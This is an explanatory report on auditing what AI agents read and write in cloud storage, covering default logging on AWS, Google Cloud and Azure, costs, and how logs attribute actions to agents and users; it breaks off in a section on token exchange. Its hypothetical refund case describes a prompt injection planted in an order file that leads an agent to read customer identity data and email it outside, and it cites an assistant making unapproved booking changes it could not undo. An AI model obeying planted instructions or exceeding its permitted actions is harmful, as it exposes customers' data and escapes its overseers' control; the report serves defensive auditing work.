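# Auditing what AI agents read and write in the cloud

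## What a record of an agent's data access has to show

Many companies keep their working data in cloud services, such as files in storage buckets, rows in databases, and customer records in business applications. These services can log each time someone reads or changes data, and auditors and security teams use the logs to work out who did it. AI agents now do some of this reading and writing, often with credentials that a company created for ordinary software or that an employee lent them. When an agent uses such credentials, the log entry is much weaker evidence of who read or changed the data than it would be for a person or an ordinary program.

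An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as calling tools or reading files, to complete a task. A task is one assignment, from the request to the final output, including everything that any sub-agents do. A chatbot that only writes text for someone to read is not an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, draws the same distinction between generative AI, which produces content for people to use, and agentic systems, which connect to other software and act without waiting for a person. Separate advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds three features that matter for auditing: agents work towards objectives that may be only loosely defined, they change their behaviour in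 response to results, and some create sub-agents.

### How an agent reaches data

The language model never touches the storage itself. It produces text, and other software acts on that text. Reading one file goes roughly like this:

1. The model outputs a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and its arguments: fetch this file from that bucket.
2. The runtime, an ordinary program that surrounds the model, picks up the call and sends a request to the storage service. It attaches a credential, such as an access key or a short-lived token.
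3. The storage service matches the credential to an identity that it knows, and checks what that identity may do.
4. If the permissions allow the request, the service returns the file. If logging is on, it also writes an entry.
5. The runtime adds the contents of the file to the model's input, and the model produces its next call.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same loop. The system takes in instructions, uses them to fetch more context, and may fetch more several times before it responds. The file returned in step 5 can therefore change which file the agent opens next.

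The identity in step 3 is the principal, under which a cloud service authorises and logs a request. When an analyst opens a file in her browser, the principal is her user account. Software uses a non-human principal, such as the service account that a nightly backup job runs under. *IAM Identities*, part of Amazon's AWS documentation, covers both kinds, and an agent can run under either.

AWS's *How IAM works* lists the information the service uses to allow or deny a request: the action, the resource, the principal, some data about the environment (network address, client software, time) and some data about the resource. The service denies requests by default. The policies must allow every part of a request, and a single explicit denial overrides any permission. The list does not include a task or purpose, so an organisation that wants the task in the log has to find a way to add it.

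### A report on refunds

In a hypothetical case, an analyst asks an agent for a report on third-quarter refunds. The agent reads 240 order files. It then reads a customer identity file that it does not need for the task, containing names, addresses and dates of birth. It writes the report to a shared folder and sends a summary to an address outside the company.

Suppose the agent shares a service account with two other reporting programs, and the company wrote down a task scope beforehand, meaning the data the task needs to read and write. The scope covers the third-quarter order files and one new report, but not the identity file or the email.

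The service account has permission to read the identity file, so the storage service allows that request as it allowed the previous 240. An investigator who searches the log for refused requests will find none.

These facts also have more than one possible explanation, and the storage log would contain the same 241 reads under each. After reading the order files, the model may have taken its next step because it misjudged what a good refund report contains. Or the box where customers explain why they want their money back may have contained, in one of those files, a sentence instructing any AI system to look up customer details and mail them out. That would be a prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an agent will read. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of phishing emails that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

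### The records that exist

A resource-side record is a log entry written by the service that holds the data. For example, an entry would show that the reporting account fetched the identity file at 10:42 one morning.

Cloud providers sort these entries by what the request touched. A management event records a change to, or a query about, a resource's configuration, such as creating a bucket or widening the reporting account's permissions a week before the refund task. A data event records a read or write of the content itself. Both terms come from *CloudTrail concepts*, AWS's description of its audit log service. AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?* gives fetching, storing and deleting a single object as examples of data events. The refund task produces 242 data events, 241 reads and one write, if someone has turned on data-event logging,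 which AWS leaves off by default. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* similarly separates Admin Activity logs from Data Access logs, though the Data Access logs also include reads of configuration.

An agent-side record is a log entry written by the system that runs the agent. It covers prompts, tool calls and results. For the refund task it would include the analyst's request word for word, and the call that sent the email. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* gives a fairly full list of what such records should hold, including:

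- the ID of the user or agent, and the model version
- the time of each action, and whether it succeeded
- the inputs, and the data, systems and tools that the model accessed
- the outputs, tool calls, handoffs and any human intervention.

A trace groups these entries into the record of one task. It consists of spans, each a timed step linked to the step that caused it. The whole refund job would be one trace, and the fetch of the 57th order file would be one span inside it. CloudTrail does not produce such traces on its own. AWS warns that CloudTrail log files are not an ordered trace of calls and that events appear in no specific order. An investigator can sort the entries by time, but with three programs on one account, sorting does not separate the agent's reads from the other programs' reads.

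The record also has to show what happened to the data. Provenance is the history of a piece of data: what it came from, which actions used or produced it, and under whose identity those actions ran. A provenance graph stores that history as links. For the outside email, the links would run from the order files, and perhaps the identity file, to the step that wrote the summary, and then to the address that received it.

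*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on the subject, distinguishes traces from provenance. A trace lets a reader inspect the steps of a run, and provenance adds the relations between them. The survey does not count one step coming after another as a relation. The fact that the agent opened the identity file before it wrote the summary does not by itself show that the summary contains any customer's name.

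### What an investigator has to establish

Google Cloud says its audit logs help answer the question "who did what, where, and when?" That question is too narrow for an agent. Someone investigating the refund report has to find out seven things and look in different places for them.

| Question | Resource-side record | Agent-side record | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Only if the agent has a principal of its own | Yes, if the runtime logs an agent ID | A link between the two names |
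| For whom? | Only if the request carries the person's identity | Yes, if the runtime logs who asked | Proof that the person authorised it |
| On which task? | No, unless a task ID travels with the request | Yes, through the trace | The same task ID in both records |
| What did it read? | Yes, with data events on | Reads through logged tools | Reads from services that keep no log |
| What did it write? | Yes, with data events on | Writes through logged tools | Writes to services that keep no log |
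| Where did the data go? | Not beyond the read | The email and its recipient | A provenance graph from source to email |
| Did the task allow it? | No, only that the permissions did | The wording of the request | A declared task scope |

The agent-side record and the storage service's log both cover reading and writing, but they differ when an agent works through code. If the agent writes a short program that opens all the order files and the runtime executes it, the agent-side record may hold one tool call, "run this program", while the storage service logs every read separately. A company that kept only the agent-side record could miss the identity file, which is reason enough to compare the two.

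An agent can also carry data from one task to another in its memory. The law firm Reed Smith's summary of the joint guidance lists memory as one of the parts of each agent, along with a language model, an input stream, tools, permissions, external data sources and an output stream. If the agent stores a few customer addresses in its memory during the refund task, it may use them next month in a task that never opens the identity file, and the storage log for that later task will not record that use.

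Companies are least likely to be able to fill in the last row of the table afterwards. In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, an opinion piece, Goli (2026), an engineer at Capital One, calls for evidence of the permissions, permitted tools and token limits in force when the action occurred, because a written policy of minimal access does not prove that the agent had minimal access that day. This is right, but in the refund case even perfect evidence of the permissions would show only that the agent was allowed to read the data. The investigator also needs a task scope declared before the run, because without one the inquiry becomes an argument about what the analyst meant by "a report on refunds".

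Goli also asks what the agent read before acting, which is how an investigator would find any sentence planted in the order file. Goli concedes that an agent that summarises public documents needs much less extensive records than one that can move money or change records. But thin records can lead to harmful delays. In 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, and by Goli's account the agency heard of it on 10 September.

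### Scripts, employees and agents

A scheduled script that produced the refund report every quarter would be far easier to audit, because its code specifies either the files to read or the rule for choosing them. An auditor can work out from the code what the log should contain and treat any other read as a fault or an intrusion.

No such list exists for the agent before the run. The analyst supplied a sentence and the model chose the files, and a second run of the same request might touch different ones. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write in NIST's post *Back to the Future* that agents can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths to achieve their goals". They had also worked on the earlier NIST draft by Booth and colleagues, which asked industry how to grant an agent least privilege, meaning only the access its work requires, when nobody can fully predict at deployment what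 that will be. The draft leaves this question open and also asks how AI agents differ from other software agents.

A minor case shows the kind of action that no list would include. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes how an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted time by making unapproved changes in the booking system. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. A booking script would not have changed the waiting list unless somebody had programmed it to.

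Employees are also unpredictable, and no company knows in advance which files an analyst will open. But when the user is an employee, the investigator usually starts from one account that belongs to one person, and can talk to that person.

The account is the easier of these to lose. NIST reports that people commonly share their own credentials with agents, and that this leaves gaps in accountability. If the refund agent had used the analyst's login, the entry for the identity file would carry her name and might not show whether she or the agent had opened it. Such an entry lacks what security specialists call non-repudiation, which means that the party behind an action cannot plausibly deny it later. An agent that hands work to sub-agents adds another link between the person and the action.

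An investigator can ask an analyst why she opened the identity file. She may lie or misremember, but she was there, and colleagues or emails may support her account. An agent asked the same question will give a fluent reply, but that reply is only more model output. Wang and colleagues grade the links in a provenance graph by source. The runtime emits some links directly, and a person or another model infers others afterwards. The links that the agent declares itself are the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored item it never mentions. The "model reasoning" that TechTarget wants in the log belongs in this weakest group. It is worth keeping because it can point an investigator towards the suspicious order file, but it does not establish that the file caused anything.

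Establishing that takes something closer to an experiment, such as running the task again without the planted sentence to see whether the agent still opens the identity file, ideally more than once because runs vary. Wang and colleagues make the same point about sub-agents, which is that a log can record that a sub-agent produced a message but not that the outcome would have been different without it. The survey describes its coverage as curated and partly made up of papers not yet peer-reviewed, but this point does not depend on that coverage because it concerns what logs can contain in principle.

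An agent is easier to investigate than an employee in one respect, because the runtime can keep a verbatim, timestamped record of every prompt, every file that entered the model's input and every tool call. No employer has a comparable record for an analyst who compiles the refund report by hand. With that full record, an investigator could find the planted sentence, or confirm that there was none, in an afternoon. If the company kept only the storage log, the investigator would have 241 reads under a shared account and no record of the email.

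## What cloud services log about reads and writes

A company that had never changed its logging settings would not even have a record of the 241 reads. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all log changes to storage configuration by default, but they don't log who opened an ordinary file until the customer turns that on. Turning it on after an incident does not recover records of earlier reads.

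### What each provider logs by default

In S3, the AWS file storage service, CloudTrail by default logs calls that create a bucket, delete it or change its access policy, but not requests for the objects inside, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. Similarly, for databases such as DynamoDB, it logs calls that manage tables by default but not data events, such as reading or changing an item.

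Google Cloud writes Admin Activity logs that customers cannot switch off. By default, it disables Data Access logs for every service except BigQuery, its data warehouse, because they "can be quite large". With these defaults, it would log the agent's reads of the refund orders if the orders were rows in a BigQuery table, but not if they were files in a Cloud Storage bucket.

Azure's storage service generates log entries for reads, writes and deletions of blobs (Microsoft's term for stored files). According to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*, Azure doesn't collect or store these entries until the customer creates a diagnostic setting, a rule that specifies where to send them. Changes to the storage account itself go to a separate activity log, which an administrator can open from the account's page in the Azure portal.

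| | AWS (S3) | Google Cloud | Azure (Blob Storage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to configuration | On by default | Always on | On, in the activity log |
| Reads and writes of files | Off | Off, except for BigQuery | Generated, but not stored |
| What the customer must set up | A trail that selects S3 data events | Data Access logs for the service | A diagnostic setting for the storage account |
| Where the entries go | An S3 bucket that the customer names | A log bucket in the project that holds the data | Log Analytics, a storage account or Event Hubs |
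| How long they last | 90 days for configuration events in Event history; trail files stay until the customer deletes them | Depends on the log bucket | Depends on the destination |
| What the provider charges for | Each data event delivered, plus storage and analysis | Additional log usage | Ingestion and retention, in Log Analytics |

### Turning on the rest

On AWS, the customer creates a trail, a configuration that delivers CloudTrail events to a bucket, and adds each resource type whose data events it wants to log. AWS lists well over a hundred types. A simple selector covers S3 objects, DynamoDB tables and Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on request), and all other types need an advanced selector. A company can therefore turn on data events and still have no record of most of what its agents read and write.

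Location can cause the same problem. A trail created in the AWS console covers all Regions enabled in the account, but a trail created from the command line covers only one by default. If the order files are in Ireland and the identity file is in Virginia, a trail for Ireland alone would contain only the 240 harmless reads.

Azure needs a diagnostic setting for each resource, with each category of entry (StorageRead, StorageWrite and StorageDelete) selected. One customer asked on Microsoft's question-and-answer site why reads and writes were appearing in the logs but deletions never did. A reply listed things to check, starting with whether the setting covered the right resource and included the deletion category. A steady flow of read and write entries gives no sign that deletions are missing, but deleting a test file and looking for its entry can reveal the gap before anyone relies on the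 log.

Azure's older Storage Analytics logging is off by default and logs requests only on a best-effort basis, according to *3.13 Ensure Storage logging is Enabled for Blob Service*, from security vendor Tenable's copy of a configuration benchmark. A missing log entry is therefore weak evidence that nobody read the file.

An investigator can also miss entries that exist. The CloudTrail console does not display S3 object reads even if a trail is logging them, so someone has to query the delivered files. On Google Cloud, a person needs the Private Logs Viewer role to see Data Access entries in the default log bucket; the ordinary Logs Viewer role is not enough. Before concluding that the refund agent read nothing, the investigator has to check the settings, the Regions and their own permissions.

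### What one entry contains

A sample entry that AWS publishes for a read in S3 Tables, its storage for tabular data, shows roughly what to expect. It holds:

- the identity behind the request, with its account and access key ID
- the time, the Region and the service
- the operation, GetObject
- the network address and the client software
- the name of the object that the caller asked for.

The response field is empty, so the entry identifies the file but does not record its contents. In the refund example, if someone overwrote the order file the next day, the entry could not show whether the file contained the planted sentence when the agent read it. To find out, the company would need to have kept either the old version of the file or the agent-side record of what entered the model's input.

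Azure entries include more detail about the permission. Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* lists fields for the time, operation, address and path, as well as whether Azure granted or denied the request, the reason, and the IDs of the role and role assignment behind the decision. This is close to the evidence of permissions in force that Goli asks for. But the entry gives only the role's ID, not its permissions, so the company also needs to know what that role allowed on the day. Azure can also log the size of each response, and a sample query from Microsoft adds up the bytes read from each container.

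All file logs count objects, and one object can hold one customer's address or a million. If the refund agent fetched an archive of all 240 order files, the storage service would log one read. The log also wouldn't show whether the agent opened the identity file to check one date of birth or to copy every row into its report. The byte count does distinguish a request for part of a file from a request for all of it.

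On Google Cloud, each audit entry includes the caller's identity and network address in a standard format. Google writes Data Access entries to the project whose data the caller accessed, so an agent that accesses data in four projects leaves entries in four places unless the company routes them to one.

Each CloudTrail entry includes a unique event ID, which an investigator needs to count events accurately. AWS warns in *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files* that log files occasionally contain duplicates, usually with the same event ID. A count of 243 data events for the refund task might mean one more access than expected, or one entry delivered twice.

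### How late entries arrive and how long they last

CloudTrail delivers log files about five minutes after a call on average, but AWS does not guarantee that timing. The security company Tracebit measured the delay and found AWS's guidance accurate. *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs*, on AWS's China site, gives a looser figure, typically within 15 minutes.

A five-minute delay in log delivery is short enough for an investigation, but an agent can finish a task in that time. If the refund agent opens the identity file at 10:42 and sends its email at 10:43, the first log entry about the file will probably arrive after the email has gone. Stopping the email therefore requires a control in the runtime or the permissions.

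The delay can be far longer when logs pass through another product. According to AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change*, AWS closed CloudTrail Lake, its managed store for searching audit events, to new customers from 31 May 2026 and pointed them to CloudWatch, its general monitoring service. Aidan Steele tried the switch and reported an eight-hour ingestion lag, according to the newsletter Last Week in AWS. One user's experience is weak evidence of what others will see, but it is a good reason to measure the delay where the security team searches the logs.

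How long CloudTrail logs are kept depends on where they are stored. Event history is free and keeps management events for 90 days, but it doesn't include data events. Log files that a trail delivers to the customer's bucket stay there indefinitely unless the customer sets a rule to delete them. Existing CloudTrail Lake customers can keep events there for up to ten years.

Ninety days is a short retention period when incidents are discovered slowly. In the Australian case that Goli describes, 84 days passed before the agency heard of the agent's access. After the same delay, a company relying on Event history would have six days left to save its record of configuration changes.

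A company can also lose log files if CloudTrail cannot reach the bucket where it stores them. AWS keeps trying to deliver the files for 30 days and charges for the attempts. A company that checks its trail only once a quarter could discover the fault after the retries have stopped.

### The agent platforms

Agents often reach data through a platform that has its own logs, which are turned on and off separately. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is the AWS platform for running agents. Classmethod (2026) lists it as the recommended replacement for Bedrock Agents Classic, which stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026.

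An agent calls an AgentCore gateway, which passes the call to the right tool. By default, CloudTrail logs when gateways are created, changed or deleted. The agent's call to the gateway, InvokeGateway, is a data event, so CloudTrail logs it only if the customer enables this, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types* explains.

To get those events, the customer needs a trail with an advanced selector. AWS's *Enable CloudTrail data event logging for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway resources* provides sample code that selects only gateway data events. If the company used only this code, it would log the refund agent's call to a tool but not the S3 reads that the tool then made, so it would also need a selector for S3 data events.

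The same AWS guide tells customers to be mindful of how long they leave this logging on for a busy gateway, which can produce thousands of entries in a short time. That advice is reasonable for debugging but doesn't suit an audit, because auditors can't use the log to check weeks when logging was off. The entries are also inexpensive to deliver, at AWS's list price of one cent per ten thousand.

Gateway entries also differ from ordinary CloudTrail entries in ways that can trip up a search:

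- They identify the caller by fields from a login token instead of the usual AWS identity, which the next section takes up.
- They place errors inside the response field. A search on CloudTrail's usual error field will miss a refused gateway call.
- They go only to the account that owns the gateway. For S3 reads across accounts, AWS normally gives both the caller and the bucket owner a copy. If a supplier owns the gateway, the customer whose agent calls it has to ask the supplier for the entries.

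CloudTrail also has data event types for AgentCore's runtime, browser, code interpreter and memory. If the refund agent saved customer addresses to its memory and used them in a later task, a company that logs S3 objects but not memory calls would have a record of the agent reading the addresses from S3, but not of it reading them again from memory.

Google takes a similar approach for its MCP servers, which let agents call its cloud services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The servers write Data Access logs when the customer turns on audit logging for the MCP service. The names of these log services end in "/mcp", so an investigator can pick out calls that came through an MCP server. Other programs can use the same servers, so the ending narrows the search but does not prove that an agent made the call.

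Azure keeps a storage-side record of a blob request only if the diagnostic setting on the storage account is turned on. This is true whichever platform runs the agent, and however detailed that platform's own records are, because every blob request goes through the storage service.

### Accesses that leave little or no trace

Full logging still has holes. Some follow from decisions by the provider, and others from the way the customer grants access.

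Google Cloud writes no audit entries for resources that are open to everyone, or to everyone with a Google login. Google says this is to protect users' identities. If an administrator opened the refund company's identity file to the public by mistake, the agent could read it without leaving an entry, even with Data Access logs fully on. The Admin Activity log would contain the administrator's change, so the investigator could learn that the file had been exposed but not who had read it. Azure, by contrast, includes "Anonymous" among the authentication types in its storage entries, so a public read can leave a record, though without a name.

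Logs record access through shared keys and shared links, but not which person or program used them. An Azure storage account has keys that open everything in it. A shared access signature (SAS), a token often embedded in a link, gives its holder some of that access. Microsoft states that these methods "provide no means of auditing individual identities", and that the investigator may have to rely on the network address and client software. Neither would help much in telling apart three reporting programs on one machine.

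A company can trace a SAS token to an agent if it gave each agent a different token and recorded who received which. Azure logs a hash of the token's signature, which is a short string computed from it. The company can compute the same hashes from its own tokens and match them to the log, as Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* describes. This fails if the agent passes its token to a sub-agent or leaves it in a file that another program reads. Microsoft recommends moving to its login service, Entra ID, and blocking shared keys. The company has to block them itself, because a storage account accepts shared keys by default, according to Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account*.

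CloudTrail can log calls to the Amazon RDS Data API, which lets a program send database queries as AWS requests. But if an agent opens an ordinary database connection and sends SQL over it, CloudTrail doesn't log the queries, because they aren't AWS API calls. If the database logs only connections, a single entry might cover both a query for third-quarter refunds and a query for every customer's date of birth. To record individual queries, the company has to turn on query logging in the database.

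Other entries exist but lack details that an investigator would expect:

- BigQuery logs reads by default, but Google removes callers' identities, network addresses and some resource names from those entries unless certain conditions hold.
- When Google Cloud refuses a read for lack of permission, it may remove the caller's email address unless the caller is a service account. An agent borrowing an employee's login could probe for files without either name appearing.
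- For calls from one Google Cloud service to another over Google's internal network, the address field just reads "private", even when a user set the call in motion.
- AWS redacts or omits some entries for refused requests between accounts.

Gaps in the logging of refused requests matter because an agent may try several ways to finish its task, and refusals would be the first sign that it had asked for files outside its permissions.

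### What full logging costs

Providers leave these logs off partly because of their volume. A company whose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, with 500 reads per task, would generate 5 million reads a day, or 150 million in 30 days.

AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events delivered to a bucket, so delivery costs $150, or 0.05 cents per task. The other costs depend on the size of the log entries. The estimates below assume 1 to 2 KiB per entry before compression, or 143 to 286 GiB over the 30 days.

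| Item | List price or assumption | Cost for 30 days of reads |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery to an S3 bucket | $0.10 per 100,000 events | $150 |
| Storage of the compressed files | $0.023 per GiB a month (assumed) | $0.33 to $1.32 for each month kept |
| Delivery to CloudWatch, with ingestion | $0.25 plus $0.50 per GiB | $107 to $215 |
| Optional five-minute summaries | $0.03 per 100,000 events | $45 |

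The storage line uses AWS's estimate that compressed log files expand five to ten times when unzipped, and the price from AWS's worked example for long retention in CloudTrail Lake. On those assumptions, keeping a full year of logs would cost at most about $16 a month. A company can send logs to CloudWatch instead of the bucket or as well as to it, and the CloudWatch line excludes any later charges for storing and searching them there. The summaries give access frequency, error rates and the most common actions. They are useful for spotting a surge, but are charged in addition to delivery and cannot replace the individual entries.

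The real bill would be higher. A selector for a bucket normally captures all reads of it, including those by backup jobs and websites, which may far outnumber the agents' reads. AWS charges again for each additional copy of the data events. If every read also passed through an AgentCore gateway with logging on, delivering the gateway entries would cost another $150. A company that sends all these logs to a commercial security product pays that vendor too.

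Analysis can raise the cost of logging on Azure as well. Microsoft notes that enabling storage logs requires no licence, but it charges for ingesting and retaining logs in Log Analytics, its search service. For an account with a very large number of requests, Microsoft suggests sending the logs to plain storage and querying the files only when needed. This suits an audit, where most entries will never be read, but it makes live monitoring harder.

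Even so, AWS's prices are low enough that cost is a poor reason to leave data events off for buckets that agents can reach. The company in this example could save $75 a month on delivery, half its bill, by logging only half its buckets. It makes more sense to use CloudTrail's filters for particular resources and operations to exclude buckets that hold nothing sensitive and receive heavy traffic.

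### The Exchange Online intrusion of 2023

In June 2023 the US State Department noticed unusual access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, through an audit event called MailItemsAccessed. This event records access to individual messages, but only some customers had it in their logs. The intruders, whom Microsoft linked to China, had used forged login tokens to read email at a number of organisations.

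At the time, Microsoft included that event only in its more expensive audit tier. The State Department had paid for that tier, but many other customers had not, so they could not have found the intrusion the same way. After criticism from US officials and security specialists, Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would give standard customers the more detailed email logs and raise their default log retention from 90 to 180 days.

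Exchange Online accepted the intruders' tokens, so the customers had no series of refused logins to notice. The refund agent's read of the identity file also succeeded, so only a record of successful reads can reveal it.

### The refund report under both settings

When the order files, the identity file and the report are all in ordinary cloud storage, the provider's records depend on the settings as follows.

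| What happened | Default settings | Reads and writes logged |
|---|---|---|
| Someone widened the reporting account's permissions a week earlier | Entry exists | Entry exists |
| The agent called a tool through a gateway | No entry | An entry, if gateway logging is on too |
| The agent read 240 order files | No entries | 240 entries |
| The agent read the identity file | No entry | One entry |
| The agent wrote the report | No entry | One entry |
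| The agent emailed the summary | No entry in the storage log | No entry in the storage log |
| One order file contained a planted instruction | No record of the text | No record of the text |

Auditing the email requires a log from the service that sent it. CloudTrail can log data events for Amazon's email service, but only if the customer selects them. Any record of a message sent through an outside provider would be in that provider's logs.

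Under default settings, the logs would show an investigator that someone had given the reporting account access to more data, but not whether the account had read any of it. Without read logs, the records would look the same whether the agent had opened none of the newly accessible files or all of them, so the lack of recorded reads is not evidence that the change did no harm.

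## How logs identify an agent and the person it acts for

Once a company logs reads, the investigator has an entry for the identity file. The entry contains the name of the principal whose credential the runtime attached to the request. Companies usually supply that credential in one of three ways. The agent can share a service account with other software, use an employee's credentials, or have its own identity and send the employee's name with the request. The storage log can contain both names only if the agent has its own identity, and the employee's name is only as reliable as the program that supplied it.

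### One read, three log entries

The entries below show the 10:42 read of the identity file under each arrangement. They simplify the format in AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* and use invented names.

On AWS, a shared service account is typically a role, a set of permissions that several programs can take on:

```
time             10:42:07
action           GetObject
object           customers/identity.csv
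identity type    AssumedRole
role             ReportingRole
session name     reporting
source identity  (absent)
```

An investigator can infer that something with access to ReportingRole read the file. That could be the agent, either of the two other reporting programs, or an engineer whom the role's policy also allows to use it. If the other programs run only at night, a daytime read suggests that it was the agent, but this evidence is circumstantial.

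Logs for tools behind Amazon Bedrock AgentCore also show, by default, the role of the small program that ran the tool, no matter who asked for the work, according to Ellin (2026) in *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?*, a post from the access-control vendor Teleport.

If the agent uses the analyst's credentials, the entry looks like this:

```
time             10:42:07
action           GetObject
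object           customers/identity.csv
identity type    IAMUser
user             analyst-17
client software  aws-cli
```

The log entry for an opened file is the one most likely to get someone wrongly accused, because its client software field doesn't reliably show whether a person or their agent opened the file. An agent can run the same command-line program as a person, and the caller's software supplies the field's value.

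AWS explains that a coding assistant running on a developer's machine takes its credentials from that machine, so the developer decides which principal it uses. Without further controls, developers often choose their own administrator credentials or a production role.

If the agent has its own role and the runtime passes on the analyst's name, the entry holds both:

```
time             10:42:07
action           GetObject
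object           customers/identity.csv
identity type    AssumedRole
role             RefundAgentRole
session name     refund-agent
source identity  analyst-17
```

If only the refund agent's runtime can use RefundAgentRole, the investigator can attribute the read to that agent and see that the runtime opened the session in the analyst's name. The entry doesn't show that she asked for the identity file or knew the agent would open it.

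### Which values the caller chooses

An AWS role has no permanent password. A program uses it like this:

1. The program calls AssumeRole, an operation of AWS's token service. It names the role and a session name, and may add session tags and a source identity.
2. AWS checks the role's trust policy, which sets out who may assume the role and can restrict the values that the caller supplies.
3. AWS returns temporary credentials.
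4. The program signs its storage requests with them, and CloudTrail logs each request under the role and the session name.

The program can then use those credentials to assume another role, which AWS calls role chaining. The values behave differently when that happens.

| Value | Who chooses it | After the next role | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | The caller, among roles that trust it | The new role replaces it | Every entry |
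| Session name | The caller, within policy | The caller picks a new one | Every entry |
| Session tags | The caller or login provider, within policy | Lost, unless marked transitive | The entry for assuming the role |
| Source identity | The caller or login provider, within policy | Persists and cannot change | The entry for assuming the role, and most later ones |

Session tags are labels such as Department = Finance. AWS allows up to 50 per session and drops them when the session assumes another role, unless the caller marked them as transitive. The tags appear in the AssumeRole log entry, so an investigator who starts from an S3 read has to find the matching AssumeRole entry to see them. AWS suggests matching on the session name, which works only if no two sessions share a name.

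AWS (2021) introduced source identity so that administrators would no longer have to piece together entries from several accounts to find the user behind a role. It is a string of 2 to 64 characters, and nobody can change it once the session has it, according to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*. If a program tries to set a different value when it moves to another role, AWS refuses the request.

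But AWS doesn't control what the string contains. An administrator can write a policy that accepts only the caller's own user name, which works well for a person who assumes a role directly. A runtime that serves forty analysts needs permission to supply forty names, and the policy can't ensure that the runtime supplies the right one. An investigator therefore has to trust the runtime's code as well as the log.

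The fixed value can also be the wrong name without anyone lying. Suppose the runtime opens a session for one analyst and, to save time, reuses it for the next. The log will record every read for the second analyst under the first analyst's name. To prevent this, the runtime has to open a new session for each person.

AWS also warns that CloudTrail does not record source identity when an AWS service acts on behalf of a federated or workforce user, meaning someone who signs in through the company's login system. A person may therefore have been involved even when this value is missing.

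Two other CloudTrail fields can help with attribution. When a caller comes through IAM Identity Center, AWS's login service for employees, the onBehalfOf field holds the user's Identity Center ID. When an outside supplier acts in a customer's account through temporary delegated access, invokedByDelegate holds the supplier's account number. If the supplier used an agent, the customer could identify the supplier from CloudTrail, but not the agent or the employee.

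### What the AWS FinOps Agent leaves in the log

The AWS FinOps Agent, still in preview, answers questions about a company's cloud bill and investigates sudden rises in cost. It uses an operator role for users' actions in the web application and an agent role to read billing and usage data. AWS's *Monitoring and observability* describes how each kind of action appears in logs.

| Action | Principal in the entry | Is the user identified? |
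|---|---|---|
| An administrator creates an agent or an integration | The administrator | Yes, directly |
| A user starts a conversation, task or automation | The operator role | Yes, by source identity |
| The agent queries costs or searches CloudTrail for that user | The agent role | Yes, by source identity |
| The same calls, if the role lacks one permission | The operator or agent role | No |
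| The agent reasons, calls a tool or replies | No CloudTrail entry; the agent's internal journal | Not in CloudTrail |

The user's identity reaches the agent's own data requests if the company has set up the roles correctly, in particular by allowing sts:SetSourceIdentity. The AWS setup guide states that without this permission the service can still assume the role, but later log entries lack the source identity. Because the agent keeps answering questions about costs, the omission can go unnoticed until an investigator looks for the user's name. Ordinary callers that pass a source identity without the permission get an error, which is less convenient but much better for an audit because it reveals the problem immediately.

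Even when a role is configured correctly, the logs may not identify the person. AWS sets an internal identifier on the session, which begins with AIDA for an IAM user and AROA for an assumed role. An AROA identifier on its own identifies only the role. If ten analysts sign in through one role, which is common in companies with a central login system, the identifier may only narrow the search to those ten. CloudTrail's longer form adds a colon and the session name, but it can't be used as a source identity because colons aren't allowed there.

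The agent can also start work without a user in the web application, when AWS detects a cost anomaly. AWS describes the stamping for roles that the service assumes on behalf of a web application user, but does not specify whose identity, if anyone's, is attached to an investigation triggered by an event. A company that relies on these automations should run one and check which identity, if any, appears in the log entries.

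The trust policy in the setup guide lets any FinOps agent in the account use the role, so the role name alone does not distinguish between agents that share it. A company with several agents can give each one its own role and replace the wildcard in that role's trust policy with the agent's ID.

### Fields that mark a request as coming through an AI tool

A company that doesn't want to create a role for every assistant can use the MCP servers that AWS runs. When an agent reaches S3 through one of these servers, the log entry records this, even if the agent uses the analyst's credentials. A sample entry from AWS shows a GetObject request under a developer's role with "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com" in the invokedBy field. AWS adds this value, so the caller cannot forge it.

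The same value replaces the network address and the client software in that entry, so the investigator can't get the address of the analyst's machine from it. The MCP server's own entry also has an address field, a session ID and a copy of the request parameters. If the analyst connected through OAuth, a common protocol for letting one program access another on a user's behalf, AWS also records when she authorised the client and links later calls to that sign-in session. The authorisation entry includes the client's ID, which can help identify the software she authorised.

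AWS acknowledges that the mark doesn't cover every request an agent makes. Many coding assistants can run shell commands. If the agent fetches the identity file with an ordinary AWS command, the request bypasses the MCP server, and the log entry looks exactly like one for a command the analyst typed. The mark is therefore good evidence that a request came through an MCP server, but a reviewer can infer almost nothing from its absence about whether an agent made the request.

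Companies that run their own MCP servers have to add a mark themselves, such as the session tag AccessType = AI. AWS points out that the server's code sets this tag, so an investigator must also establish that nobody had modified the server.

### Tokens that name both parties

AWS roles work within AWS, but many services outside it accept tokens, which are signed statements from a login provider about who is calling. The relevant specification for delegation is RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 2020.

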